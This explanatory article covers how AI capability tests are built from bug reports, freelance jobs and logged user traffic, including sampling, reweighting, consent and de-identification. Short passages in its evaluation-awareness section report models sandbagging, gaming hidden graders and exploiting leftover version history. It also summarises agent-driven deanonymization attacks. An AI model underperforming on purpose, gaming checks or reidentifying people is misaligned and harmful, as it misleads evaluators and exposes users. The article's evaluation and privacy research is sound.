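# Building AI capability tests from real work and production traffic

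## What a test built from real work consists of

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Many established tests of language models resemble school exams or programming puzzles, in which someone writes questions for the test and a script checks the answers. Developers and outside evaluators increasingly build tests from work that people were already doing, such as bug reports in software projects, jobs on freelance platforms, or requests that users typed into an AI product. A task of this kind is a *sourced task*, meaning that the work or request existed before anyone planned to test a model with it. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives the usual reason for this extra effort: academic tests and coding contests fall short of what people handle in their everyday work.

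Everyday work has to be turned into a test. A developer at Meta told the company's AI coding assistant that "the power search filter is not working properly", then pointed to a file and asked the assistant to make the filter work the same way. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026) quote this request in *REAP*. It is one of 132 that they turned into a benchmark, a fixed collection of test tasks with a common scoring method. A colleague at the next desk could probably have acted on the request, but an evaluator who has only the words cannot, because they don't specify which code is broken, what "the same way" refers to or how to tell whether the filter works again.

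### The five parts of a task

To score a model on that request, the builder needs the request itself, a starting state, a set of tools, a reference outcome and a grader. Real work supplies some of these in usable form but very little of the others.

The *request* is what the model reads, and the people building the test often rewrite it. Jha and colleagues could keep the developers' exact words because they used only conversations with a single developer message, and only code changes that came from a single conversation. Most logged work doesn't meet those conditions. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built tasks from records of developers working with coding assistants, and 87.6% of those tasks depended on something the developer added, clarified or revised after the opening message. They therefore had a model write a new task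 statement that includes every requirement still in force at the end. Other builders expand the request because the original left out context that the people involved already knew. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) put the full context into each prompt, and they acknowledge that finding the context is part of the job in real life.

The *starting state* is the files, software, data and services as they stood when the original work began. For the search filter, that means Meta's codebase before the repair. Jha and colleagues could not restore that state exactly, because Meta's code search and similar services follow the current code and old versions of its tools expire. Instead, they took the current codebase and reversed the one change that had fixed the filter. This brings the bug back, but the code and tools around it have changed. Every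 attempt also has to begin from a fresh copy of the starting state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, Anthropic's guide for people who build such tests, describes the model Claude gaining an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier attempts.

*Tools* matter because the system under test is usually an agent, a language model that acts over many steps by editing files, running commands or searching. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. Anthropic calls this the agent harness and uses "evaluation harness" for the separate software that runs the tasks and collects the grades. The trajectory is the full record of one run, including its messages, visible reasoning, tool calls and results.

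People rarely record everything they worked with. Lu and colleagues had to search their session logs for programs that the projects' own files did not declare, and found at least one in 179 of 242 tasks. The score also depends on which harness the builder chooses. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the model Kimi K3 solved 39.3% of tasks in one harness and 30.9% in another, partly because it hit the 45-minute limit twice as often in the second. Readers therefore need to know both the model and the harness to interpret a score.

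The *reference outcome* is a result that somebody already accepted, here the code change that Meta's reviewers approved and merged. The builder hides it from the agent. It shows that the task is possible, and it lets the builder check the grader, since a grader that rejects the known good answer is faulty. Real work supplies plenty of reference outcomes, but accepted work is not always good. When Lu and colleagues had a language model check the quality of changes that developers had committed to their projects, 34 of 309 failed. They discarded those tasks because either the original code was poor or the criteria were too harsh. The reference is also not the only right answer, since another engineer might have repaired the filter differently and just as well.

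That leaves the *grader*, which is whatever decides whether an output succeeds: software tests, a human, a model acting as judge, or a mix. Here real work supplies least. A reviewer approved the repair, or a client paid the invoice, and neither left behind a rule that could be applied to somebody else's attempt. Jha and colleagues used fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the correct change and pass after it. They assembled them in steps:

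- A service in Meta's build system listed existing tests that the changed files were likely to affect, leaving out any that did not currently pass.
- A language model read each test and dropped those with no real connection to the change.
- The builders ran the remaining tests three times on the code without the repair. They treated the first two runs as warm-up, because early runs often failed for reasons unrelated to the code, and kept a test only if it failed on the third.

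This works where a company already has a large stock of tests. In the public part of Lu and colleagues' data, 57.9% of the reference changes touched no test files, so the builder had to supply the tests. Passing tests is also weaker evidence than a reviewer's approval because, as Jha and colleagues acknowledge, a narrow patch could pass the tests without doing what the developer wanted.

### Where the tasks come from

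Builders draw on five main kinds of source, and each leaves a different part of the job undone.

Repository issues are bug reports and feature requests in software projects, often public ones. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known benchmark built from them, pairs each issue with the merged change that resolved it and the tests that came with that change, so nearly all five parts already exist.

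Freelance jobs come with a brief, input files, a finished deliverable and a price. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues collected 240 such projects for *Remote Labor Index* (2025), mostly by paying freelancers for samples of past work. The projects don't come with a grader, so people have to judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's version.

Professional work products include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. An experienced practitioner starts with the document and writes the request that would have led to it. OpenAI describes the deliverables in GDPval as either actual pieces of work or pieces constructed to resemble them, so the test may mix sourced and invented material.

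Bug bounties are payments that organisations offer to outsiders who find and report security flaws. A test builder can take a description of the flaw from the outsider's report and its monetary value from the payment, but still needs a copy of the vulnerable software that an agent can attack without harming anyone.

The last source is production traffic, which consists of the requests that real users send to a deployed AI system and the system's replies and tool calls. A builder can convert a logged session into a runnable task, as Meta has done. Without a reference outcome, a builder can instead run a deployment simulation, which replays the start of real conversations with a new model to see how it would respond. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method.

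The alternative to all five is to write tasks from scratch. The author then decides what the request contains, can keep the answer off the internet and can design the task around the grader. Lu and colleagues cite DeepSWE, a coding benchmark whose makers had engineers write original tasks so that none could have appeared in a model's training data. Writing tasks this way takes a lot of work. Lu and colleagues put another hand-written benchmark, FrontierCode, at more than 40 hours per task. Written tasks also tend to be tidier than real requests, because authors include what a solver needs to know and people at work often leave it out. The Meta requests, for example, used internal names without defining them and referred to earlier code changes by number. A benchmark author would be unlikely to invent such details, and an agent that can't handle them will disappoint its users even if it does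 well on tidier problems.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Capability is whether an agent can do something, such as get into a locked database. Tendency, which researchers also call propensity, is whether it will try, for instance when a user asks for a routine report. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against inferring tendency from capability, since proof of an ability is weak evidence about when the system will use it.

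Logged traffic can be used to test what a model can do or to estimate how often it misbehaves. Meta used logged requests to find out which models could make the repair. OpenAI replayed logged conversations mainly to estimate how often a new model would misbehave, for instance by lying about its use of tools. A builder has to decide which purpose the test serves, because the scores are interpreted differently. In a capability evaluation, one success without cheating proves that the system can do the task at least sometimes. A failure proves much less, because the model may lack the ability, the harness may have interfered, or the grader may have rejected a good answer. Anthropic's engineers report that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench, then 95% after they corrected grading faults and loosened the harness.

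### Contamination and evaluation awareness

A correct answer is weak evidence that a system can solve a problem if the model has been exposed to the test's tasks or answers. This exposure is called contamination, and it can happen in two ways. The model may have seen the material in training, which is a risk for any issue whose solution has been public for years. Or the agent may look the answer up during the run. Some developers at Meta had named the relevant code change in their requests, so an agent with ordinary access to the company's version control could have fetched the finished solution by its number. Jha and colleagues removed those conversations.

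Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. It depends on evaluation cues, which are features of a task or its surroundings that distinguish it from ordinary use. For example, Mazeika and colleagues give every agent a note that no client would send, listing the file formats their evaluation platform can display. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that some frontier systems can now recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour accordingly.

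A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort tests of its tendencies, because it may behave well only when it believes it is being watched. Less obviously, this awareness can also distort tests of ability, partly because the model may hold back. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) defines capability sandbagging as deliberate underperformance that makes a model look less capable, so that it avoids the restrictions a high score would trigger. One sign is correct reasoning followed by a wrong final answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers have observed sandbagging in experiments. Sandbagging makes scores too low in the very cases where a low score is most reassuring.

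A model that notices it is being tested may also try harder than usual, and extra effort can improve results. Patwardhan and colleagues added instructions that demanded thorough checks, including one that warned "you will fail the task if you skip this step". The share of agents that visually inspected their own deliverables rose from 15% to 97%, and graders preferred the model's work five percentage points more often. Because the experiment changed the instructions, it does not show that models make the same extra effort on their own when they notice a test. If they do, the score may fairly measure the best the system can do but overstate what an ordinary user will get.

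Finally, the model may try to satisfy the grader instead of the user. OpenAI reports that models sometimes reason about what an evaluator might like. In the search filter task, a model could guess which behaviour the hidden tests cover, fix only that and leave the rest broken. The score would then overstate how useful the repair is to the developer who asked for it, even though no answer had leaked.

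Because these distortions run in different directions, subtracting a fixed amount from the score can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested. Recognizing a test also doesn't prove distortion, since the model may behave just as it would have otherwise.

### What realism costs

Contamination is the first drawback of using real work, because such work tends to leave a record, often including the answer, that a model may have seen in training. Privacy is another, because real requests contain names, client documents and proprietary code. A builder may need permission to use them and may never be able to publish the resulting test. Jha and colleagues could not release their tasks, and *Benchmark Factory* (2026), which also drew on a company's internal code, could not release its tasks either. When tasks are withheld, outsiders have to take the scores largely on trust.

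Grading also gets harder. Anthropic's engineers call a task good when two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and much valuable work doesn't meet that standard. Builders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria with scoring rules, but Mazeika and colleagues found that a design could meet every criterion and still fall below professional standards. The fourth drawback is that conversion leaves cues that the task is a test, such as a rewritten request, a disconnected service or a blanked-out name.

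Reducing one of these problems can make another worse. Private code is less likely to have been in a model's training data, but other researchers can't check tasks built from it. Anthropic's engineers advise that the task description should make clear everything the grader checks. They cite a task that asked for a script without saying where to save it, although its tests checked only one location. Adding the file path makes such a test fair, but it also makes the request a little less like what a developer in a hurry would type.

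## Choosing the source and drawing the sample

The source limits the kinds of work a test can contain, and the sample determines how much each kind counts towards the score. Before choosing either, the builder has to say whose work the test should represent. A question like "How good is this agent at coding?" is too vague to sample from. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) ask builders to specify a population of users, a product, a rule for which sessions count and a measurement period. A builder might write "requests that our own developers typed into our coding assistant in September, in sessions of three messages or more".

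The sampling period matters because usage changes quickly. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from open-source developers who chose to publish logs of their work with coding agents. The share of agent-produced code that ended up in the developers' saved changes rose from 44.3% in the April release to 59.4% by September. New contributors may explain part of the rise, since the number of repositories grew from 205 to 707, but a test matched to the April data would be out of date either way.

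The builder should also say what decision depends on the score. Choosing between two models requires only a correct ranking, but predicting how many requests will succeed requires an accurate success rate, which depends heavily on the mix of tasks.

### What each source contains

People write differently for a colleague than for an AI system. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared 718 opening requests from SWE-chat with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of the issue-based benchmark SWE-bench. In 88% of the real requests, the developer named the bug or feature and added at most minor context, such as a link. This was true of only 7% of the benchmark problems. People who file bug reports usually describe how to reproduce the fault, because a maintainer who has never met them has to understand it.

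| Source | Who wrote the request, and for whom | What the source leaves out | Answer key | Who can get access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repository issues | Users and developers, for a project's maintainers | Private code, most planning and review, issues nobody resolved | The merged change, often with tests | Anyone, if the project is public |
| Freelance jobs | A client, for a paid outsider | Work that firms keep in-house, jobs that fell through | The deliverable the client accepted, without a scoring rule | Clients, platforms and freelancers; outsiders can buy past work |
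| Professional work products | A manager or client, for a practitioner; often a practitioner rewrites the request for the test | Conversations and background knowledge behind the document, abandoned drafts | The finished document | Whoever owns the document, and people they allow to use it |
| Bug bounties | An organisation, for outside security researchers; a researcher then writes the report | Flaws nobody found or reported | The report, the payment and sometimes the repair | Anyone for published reports; otherwise the organisation and the platform |
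| Production traffic | A user, for an AI system | Work people don't give to AI, and whatever they do outside the product | Usually none; sometimes an edit the user kept | The company running the system; anyone for logs that users publish |

When no source fits on every count, the builder should usually give most weight to who wrote the requests and which requests are missing from the source. With extra work, the builder can write tests for tasks that came without an answer key, but can't recover requests that never entered the source.

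An outside evaluator often has no access to production traffic. Slinko and colleagues allow the closest public collection as a provisional substitute if the builder discloses this. Such collections have their own biases. For example, SWE-chat contains no company-owned code, and about 16% of its sessions come from one repository, owned by the maker of the logging tool.

### Most sources record finished work

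Merged changes, paid invoices and accepted edits are useful as reference outcomes because they show that somebody finished the job. But a sample drawn only from them leaves out the jobs that people gave up on, which probably include some of the hardest.

SWE-chat shows how much missing sessions could change a result. A session enters the collection only if the developer saves some of the resulting code, so a developer who abandons everything the agent did may leave no record. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate the success of the recorded sessions, and the average was 73.2 out of 100. They calculated that if every missing session deserved a zero, the average would fall to 65.9 with 10% of all sessions missing, 58.6 with 20%, and 51.2 with 30%. The true share of missing sessions is unknown.

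Who finished the work also affects how hard the test is. A freelance project that a human completed may still be far beyond any AI system. By contrast, Jha and colleagues built Harvest, their Meta benchmark, from requests where the developer had kept code written by the company's assistant. Harvest is therefore biased towards work that an earlier AI system could at least help with. Even so, the five models they tested solved only 42.9% to 58.2% of its tasks.

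Builders then add filters, so two benchmarks from the same kind of source can test quite different work. Lu and colleagues required between 100 and 5,000 changed lines, not counting tests, and dropped work that only touched documentation or needed outside credentials. The median change in Harvest is 39 lines long, so at least half of its tasks would have been too small for Lu and colleagues.

Automated filters also make mistakes. Jha and colleagues had a language model discard requests that no software test could check. Two of them reviewed 100 of its decisions and found that it had wrongly discarded 10 requests and wrongly kept 3. Some of the lost requests were as ordinary as "Can you add some logs". A builder should record how many requests each filter removes and have people grade an agent's work on a small sample of the removed requests. Otherwise the builder can't tell whether the filters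 made the test easier or harder.

### Three ways to draw a sample

In a uniform sample, every eligible request has the same chance of selection, so the results estimate how well the agent would do on a typical request. Uniform sampling suits replays of logged conversations, where large samples are easy to run. A small sample, though, will include very few examples of rare kinds of work. A type that makes up 2% of traffic will supply about two tasks in a sample of 100.

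The builder must also choose the unit to count. If the unit is a message, a developer who sends eight messages in a session counts eight times as much as one who sends a single message. A busy project can dominate the sample in the same way. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which simulates users from recorded coding sessions, takes at most eight additional SWE-chat sessions from each repository. The cap increases variety, but the sample no longer reflects how much each project used its agents.

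A stratified sample first divides the requests into types and then takes a set number from each. Taking equal numbers shows which kinds of work the agent can do, because every type gets enough tasks for its own score. Taking numbers in proportion to traffic serves the same purpose as a uniform sample, with less risk of drawing an unrepresentative sample by chance. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used the proportional version to choose 300 candidates from 14,603 logged coding requests. It set quotas on six properties at once, including task type and user role, and repeatedly picked the request that filled the largest remaining gaps. On each property, the sample would have matched the traffic exactly if at most 2.3% of the candidates had been moved to another category. For a pool of three SWE-bench variants, that share ranged from 23% to 79%, depending on the property.

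A difficulty-selected sample keeps the tasks most likely to separate strong systems from weak ones, which makes it useful for comparing models. Shi and colleagues cut their 300 candidates to 129 partly by removing trivial edits and simple lookups. They tried to preserve the mix of requests, but the close match they report is for the 300 candidates, not the final 129. Agents probably do well on trivial edits, so a score on the 129 is likely to understate everyday success. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) goes further, using 75 tasks picked by hand from three benchmarks for their complex, layered instructions. Such a set is useful for testing how agents handle long, demanding jobs, but not for estimating how often users bring them.

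Builders sometimes measure difficulty by running a model and keeping the tasks it fails. That model will then look worse than other models partly because the builders selected tasks it had already failed.

### What JetBrains users ask their agents

Matching a sample to traffic requires measuring the traffic. Slinko and colleagues at JetBrains studied 4,782 sessions in which developers used a coding agent inside the company's programming environments. They analysed only the users' messages, of which there were about 14,000. A language model assigned each message to one of 16 types, such as bug fix, planning, code review or a request to run something.

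Just over half the sessions (50.9%) had a single user message, and 33% had three or more. The study is about interactive work, so it concentrates on the sessions with three or more. A test drawn from all sessions would consist mostly of single requests.

Bug fixes made up 25.9% of JetBrains users' messages and new features 18.9%. In SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, these two types account for 93.8% of tasks. JetBrains users also asked for plans, reviews and refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does). In the longer sessions, 6.1% of messages asked how the project's own code worked and 9.7% were general programming questions. Users also switched between types within a session, for instance requesting a feature, then asking about existing behaviour, then asking for a review. Opening messages averaged 30.7 words and later ones 16 to 19, whereas a benchmark usually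 gives one detailed description at the start.

The type labels are only moderately reliable. When three language models classified the same 100 sessions, any two of them agreed on 76.1% of labels on average, and nobody checked the labels against a formal set of human judgments. The classifier also saw each message on its own, so it had little context for short follow-ups. The contrast with SWE-Bench Pro is too large for labelling errors to explain, but small differences between types are less reliable.

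### Turning verified tasks into conversations

Slinko and colleagues call the pattern of session lengths, message types and switches between types a *task flow*. Their method, SWE-TaskFlow, brings an existing benchmark closer to a measured task flow. It keeps the code, the requested change and the final tests, and alters only the messages the agent receives.

First, a language model splits the original issue into three successive messages. It must keep every requirement, add none, copy technical details exactly, and give the agent something to act on in each message. Of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, 700 remained after this step and its checks.

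Second, a model writes up to three questions per task about how the project's code works, each with a hidden reference answer. A question must have the same answer before and after the repair and must not reveal the repair. A script must also produce evidence for the answer in a clean copy of the code, which rules out questions such as why the developers chose a particular design. The builders ended up with 467 usable questions, which covered only 255 of the 700 tasks.

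They then searched for the number and order of questions that best matched the JetBrains sessions, using a score they call TFAS:

$$\text{TFAS} = 100 \times (S_L \times S_T \times S_R)^{1/3}, \qquad S_k = 1 - \text{JSD}(P_k, Q_k)$$

Here $L$ stands for session length, $T$ for message type and $R$ for the transitions from one type to the next. $P_k$ is the distribution in real traffic and $Q_k$ the distribution in the benchmark. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are, from 0 when identical to 1 when they don't overlap. A perfect match on all three scores 100. The original tasks score 0 against sessions of three or more messages, because each has only one message and the three parts are multiplied together.

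Splitting alone raised the score to 59.6, and adding questions in the best arrangement raised it to 77.8. Placing the questions at random gave 77.1, so searching for the best arrangement added little. The larger obstacle is that the new benchmark leaves out planning, code review and several other common requests. Slinko and colleagues say it is unclear how to check answers to planning and review requests automatically.

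In the pilot, four models attempted all 700 tasks three times in each format. Splitting the issue roughly doubled the cost per task but had no consistent effect on how many tasks the models solved. Some models did better and some worse, by about as much as their scores varied between repeated runs. Adding the questions raised the cost moderately and also produced no stable change in the solve rate. The models answered between 69.8% and 83.0% of the questions correctly. Slinko and colleagues ran no significance tests, so a small effect on solve rates remains possible.

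*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 tasks in three ways, with the same final requirements and tests each time. The models completed 40.3% of the tasks when they received all the requirements at the start, 51.6% when the requirements arrived in stages, and 64.1% when they also received reports of what was still broken.

The two experiments differ in what the simulated user knows. In SWE-TaskFlow, the messages are fixed before the agent starts. Feng and colleagues check the software after each stage, leave out requests the agent has already satisfied and, in the third format, point out failures. The help users give as they react to the work may therefore matter more than the number of messages, although the tasks also differ.

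### Can one benchmark be realistic for everyone?

Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark for coding agents is universally realistic. They base this on three public collections of coding sessions, which differ from the JetBrains data and from one another when classified in the same way. SpecStory is closest to the JetBrains data but has more planning. DataClaw consists largely of short instructions to run things, and SWE-chat is mostly execution and planning.

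The comparison relies on diagrams and doesn't measure the distance between the collections. It also can't separate the effect of the product from the effect of who volunteered their logs. This hardly matters to someone building a test, because a mix of requests borrowed from another product could be wrong in either case. Other measurements also suggest that the mix varies between collections. Shi and colleagues classed 13.8% of their labelled coding requests as bug fixes, about half the JetBrains share, though the two teams defined their categories differently.

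However, a different mix of requests can change which model ranks first only if the models have different strengths. Slinko and colleagues don't show a model that leads on one mix and trails on another. In a related test, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 SWE-bench tasks to contain only as much information as real users typically give. The solve rate fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. MiMo V2.5 Pro moved from fourth place to second, but the best and worst models kept their places.

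The claim is therefore convincing for anyone who wants to predict how often an agent will succeed with particular users, but much less certain for someone who only wants to find the best model. A single large collection of tasks might serve many groups of users if its builders published results for each type of work and readers applied their own weights.

### Reweighting a score to match traffic

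Take an example with invented numbers. An agent solves 70% of bug fixes, 40% of features and 30% of refactorings. A test set consists of 80% bug fixes, 10% features and 10% refactorings, so the agent scores 63%. Among the company's real requests the shares are 30%, 40% and 30%. The expected success rate there is

$$0.30 \times 70\% + 0.40 \times 40\% + 0.30 \times 30\% = 46\%$$

In general, the estimate is $\sum_k w_k p_k$, where $w_k$ is the share of traffic that belongs to type $k$ and $p_k$ is the agent's success rate on test tasks of that type. If this estimate is lower than the unweighted success rate, the test set had too many of the tasks the agent is good at, and the drop doesn't mean the agent got worse.

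The formula fails when the test contains no tasks of some type that appears in the traffic. Suppose that the three types above make up only 80% of the company's traffic, in the same proportions, and the other 20% is questions about code. The test doesn't measure performance on those questions, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 36.8% to 56.8%. SWE-Bench Pro similarly lacks some types of task that JetBrains users have.

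Reweighting also fails when tasks of the same type differ between the test and real life. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, cutting requests down to a realistic level of detail reduced success on bug fixes by 5.2 to 11.8 points, depending on the model. New weights can't correct this, because the 70% score would be wrong. The same problem arises when builders remove easy tasks from every type.

Small groups make the estimate unstable. With 100 tasks in the 80/10/10 set, the 30% for refactorings rests on three successes out of ten. One more success would raise the reweighted estimate by three points. If each task is an independent draw that the agent attempts once, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

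$$\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\, \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of test tasks of type $k$. This comes to about 7.7 points for the 80/10/10 set and 4.7 points for a set of the same size with shares of 30/40/30. A builder who knows the traffic in advance should therefore draw the right mix from the start.

The weights can be wrong too. Shi and colleagues could assign a task type to only 7,590 of their 14,603 coding requests. Requests labelled as bug fixes were 13.8% of the labelled requests and 7.2% of all requests, and the true share depends on how many of the unlabelled requests were also bug fixes.

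Even correct weights measure only how common a request is. A command that deletes data may be rare in the logs and still matter more than a hundred small edits. Slinko and colleagues recommend testing rare but important requests separately and reporting the result next to the main score, because a sample matched to traffic will contain almost none of them.

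## Consent, privacy and confidential material

A builder who has drawn a sample still needs permission to use it, often from more than one person. *SWE-WhatIf* invited people to contribute their own coding-agent sessions. Its consent form explains that an upload includes every command the agent ran, the output of those commands, and the contents of every file the agent read or wrote. Some of those files may belong to an employer or contain a customer's data, and the contributor can give permission only for their own material.

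### User logs

WildChat, a widely used public collection of chatbot conversations, relies on explicit consent. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on a public website from April 2023 to May 2024. Users first had to accept an agreement on how the researchers would collect, use and share their data, then confirm in a second window that the researchers might publish it. The first release contained about a million conversations.

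Developers' agent sessions enter SWE-chat when they install a tool that logs the sessions and push the logs to a public branch of their repository. Baumann and colleagues treat this as opting in. But agreeing to publish a log isn't quite the same as agreeing to its use in a benchmark, and some contributors to a shared repository may not have made the choice themselves.

A company that runs an AI system usually relies on its terms and the user's settings for consent. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, data sharing is on by default for personal ChatGPT accounts, though users can switch it off, and it is off by default for business, education and API customers (the API lets other software call the model). OpenAI also doesn't use temporary chats to improve its models. Personal ChatGPT users who never open the settings are therefore treated as having agreed, whereas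 WildChat users had to agree twice.

The ChatGPT setting is about training, which is different from running a test. Even so, when OpenAI replayed about 1.3 million conversations to predict how new models would behave, it used only conversations from people who allowed model improvement. OpenAI is more explicit with API customers, telling them that any data they choose to share will be used for both evaluation and training. Other builders should also name evaluation in their consent text. Because developers' terms differ and change, builders should keep a copy of the terms that were in force when each conversation took place.

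### Employer code

The developer who typed a request often doesn't own the code it refers to. A public project's licence determines what others may do with its code, and Baumann and colleagues include only repositories whose licences allow redistribution. A company decides how its private code may be used. Meta, for example, could build a test from its own codebase but could not release the tasks.

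An AI developer that serves other companies may hold a lot of their code without permission to test on it. OpenAI lets a customer organisation opt in for a project or for everyone, so the employees who wrote the messages may not have made the choice themselves. To simulate how coding agents would behave inside the company, OpenAI used 120,000 agent runs by its own employees. This avoids the need for customers' permission, but OpenAI's staff may work quite differently from its customers.

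### Client work products

A report or spreadsheet may belong to the client, the worker or the worker's employer, depending on their contracts, which can become a problem when workers are asked to share it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing a *Wired* investigation, reports that OpenAI asked contractors for files from past and current jobs, along with the original requests, to train and evaluate its models. The company reportedly gave them a tool for removing confidential details.

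Legal experts cited in Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data* see a significant intellectual-property risk, because OpenAI relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential. A contractor would probably remove a client's name but might not realise that a pricing formula is a trade secret. Paying the contractor also doesn't give the test's builder permission to use a file that someone else owns. It is safer to get the owner's written permission to use the file in the test, to send it to the companies whose models will attempt the task, and to publish any excerpts.

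### What the law and contracts add

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most uses of information about identifiable people. A builder needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the person's own interests don't override. Under purpose limitation, an organisation that collected data for one stated purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Somebody who pasted a tenancy agreement into a chatbot for a summary may not have expected it to become a test task. The GDPR treats scientific research with suitable safeguards as compatible with the original purpose, but a company comparing products before a purchase can't assume that its test counts as research.

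The GDPR also distinguishes pseudonymised data from anonymous data. Pseudonymised data has a code or placeholder in place of the name, but someone with additional information can still connect it to the person. The GDPR still applies to anyone who can make that connection. Anonymous data falls outside the regulation, but before treating data as anonymous, the builder has to consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, the time and the available technology. A log that counted as anonymous when identification took days of expert work may no longer count once software can do it cheaply.

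Contracts can restrict material that contains no personal data. A merger plan, for example, remains confidential even after the test builder removes every name.

### De-identification step by step

A careful builder can combine the methods of several projects:

1. **Remove account data.** Zhao and colleagues used each IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) to look up a country and state. They then replaced it with a hash, a code computed from the address.
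2. **Search the text for personal details.** WildChat and SWE-chat both used Microsoft's Presidio, which finds names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar details.
3. **Search for credentials.** Baumann and colleagues used a second tool, TruffleHog, to find passwords and access keys that developers had left in their sessions.
4. **Insert consistent placeholders.** *SWE-WhatIf* changed email addresses to person1@example.com, person2@example.com and so on, which lets a reader tell two people apart. It also deleted the folder names between the user's home folder and the project.
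5. **Let the contributor check.** The *SWE-WhatIf* software made these replacements on the participant's own computer and showed each one before the upload. The researchers ran the search again on their server.
6. **Try to identify people in the result.** *AgentDoxx* (2026) recommends checking what a search-enabled agent retrieves as well as what it states, because a defence may block one and not the other.

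Steps 2 and 3 catch text that looks like an identifier, but a folder called "northgate-hospital/payroll-migration" could reveal a client without containing anyone's name. Code may include internal product names, comments about colleagues, or a distinctive function that also appears in a public repository. Baumann and colleagues describe removing personal details from user prompts and agent responses, and a builder also has to search file contents and command output.

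Hashing IP addresses doesn't make a log anonymous. The same address always produces the same code, so conversations from one connection remain linked. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used these codes to follow individual users over time in a later version of WildChat, though shared and changing addresses make this unreliable. *WildVis* (2024), a public viewer for the data, lets anyone filter for conversations that share a code. A user who reveals their identity in one conversation may be identifiable in the others.

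### Evidence that people remain identifiable

In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tested whether scientists could be identified from interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had questioned 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists, and Anthropic had redacted some details. Li found 24 transcripts in which scientists mentioned published work and had an AI agent search the web for the publications. The agent returned seven high-confidence matches, and Li accepted six after comparing the transcripts with the publications. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identified the scientist. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes.

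Six transcripts are a quarter of those Li tried to match but only about 5% of all the scientists' interviews. The interviewer had also asked each scientist to describe a recent project from first idea to final output, so ordinary chat logs may offer fewer clues. Still, *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes an agent that used masked ChatGPT logs to correctly name a member of the research group that managed them. The agent combined a rough location, an affiliation, a job role, a research topic and the timing of events. This is one confirmed success, so we can't estimate from it how often such an attack would work.

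Coding logs appear to be easier to link. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied whether an AI company could match an anonymous conversation to a user it already knows. They treated the most recent quarter of two public collections as anonymous and compared it with earlier conversations using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's content). They had already removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and repository names from SWE-chat.

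The attack's threshold allowed wrong matches for at most 10% of the people who had no earlier conversations. At that setting, the attack correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the SWE-chat users who did have earlier ones, and for up to 10% of such users in WildChat. Random guessing reached at most 5% for SWE-chat and 1% for WildChat. The SWE-chat result rests on only about 30 people, and that collection is smaller, so the attack had fewer candidates to choose from. The attack also can't name someone unless the attacker has other conversations by that person under a known identity, as AI companies often do.

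Masking names in transcripts doesn't reliably stop a determined attacker from identifying people. *AgentDoxx* reports that at least one attacker still identified the person in 85.3% of a sample of transcripts after masking. The sample contained only transcripts in which attackers could identify the person before masking, so the figure is not the share of all transcripts at risk.

None of these results gives a rate for typical production traffic, but they are strong enough that a builder shouldn't promise users anonymity based on automated removal alone. Zhao and colleagues wrote in 2024 that hashing and coarse locations made it infeasible to trace a WildChat conversation to an individual. That assurance is hard to defend now, especially since later studies found sensitive information still in the data, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes.

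### What protection costs in realism

Baumann and colleagues don't collect images attached to prompts. A request to make a page look like the attached screenshot then can't be carried out, so the test builder has to drop it or describe the picture in words. Replacing private details with placeholders keeps more of the task intact, but addresses ending in example.com are common in documentation and rare in real projects, so a model may detect from them that the task is artificial.

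Limits on what people hand over can also leave a test's starting state incomplete. *SWE-WhatIf* rebuilt each participant's project from the files that appeared in the recorded session. Participants didn't have to upload a whole repository, but the agents had no installed dependencies, running services or network access as a result. One participant complained that the simulated user kept demanding a live test after the agent had explained that it couldn't run one.

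Rewriting prompts may offer the worst trade-off between privacy and realism. Pham and colleagues tried one tool that made the wording of every message more formal, and another that replaced names with labels and removed emoji, unusual capitals and catchphrases. Neither substantially reduced the share of users that the attack linked. A builder who rewrites requests this way loses the hurried wording that made them realistic and gains little privacy.

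Excluding whole groups of users is harder to correct. A sample that follows OpenAI's defaults leaves out business customers that haven't opted in, temporary chats and anyone who switched off sharing. Those users probably bring more confidential work than others, and the builder can't measure how their requests differ without looking at them.

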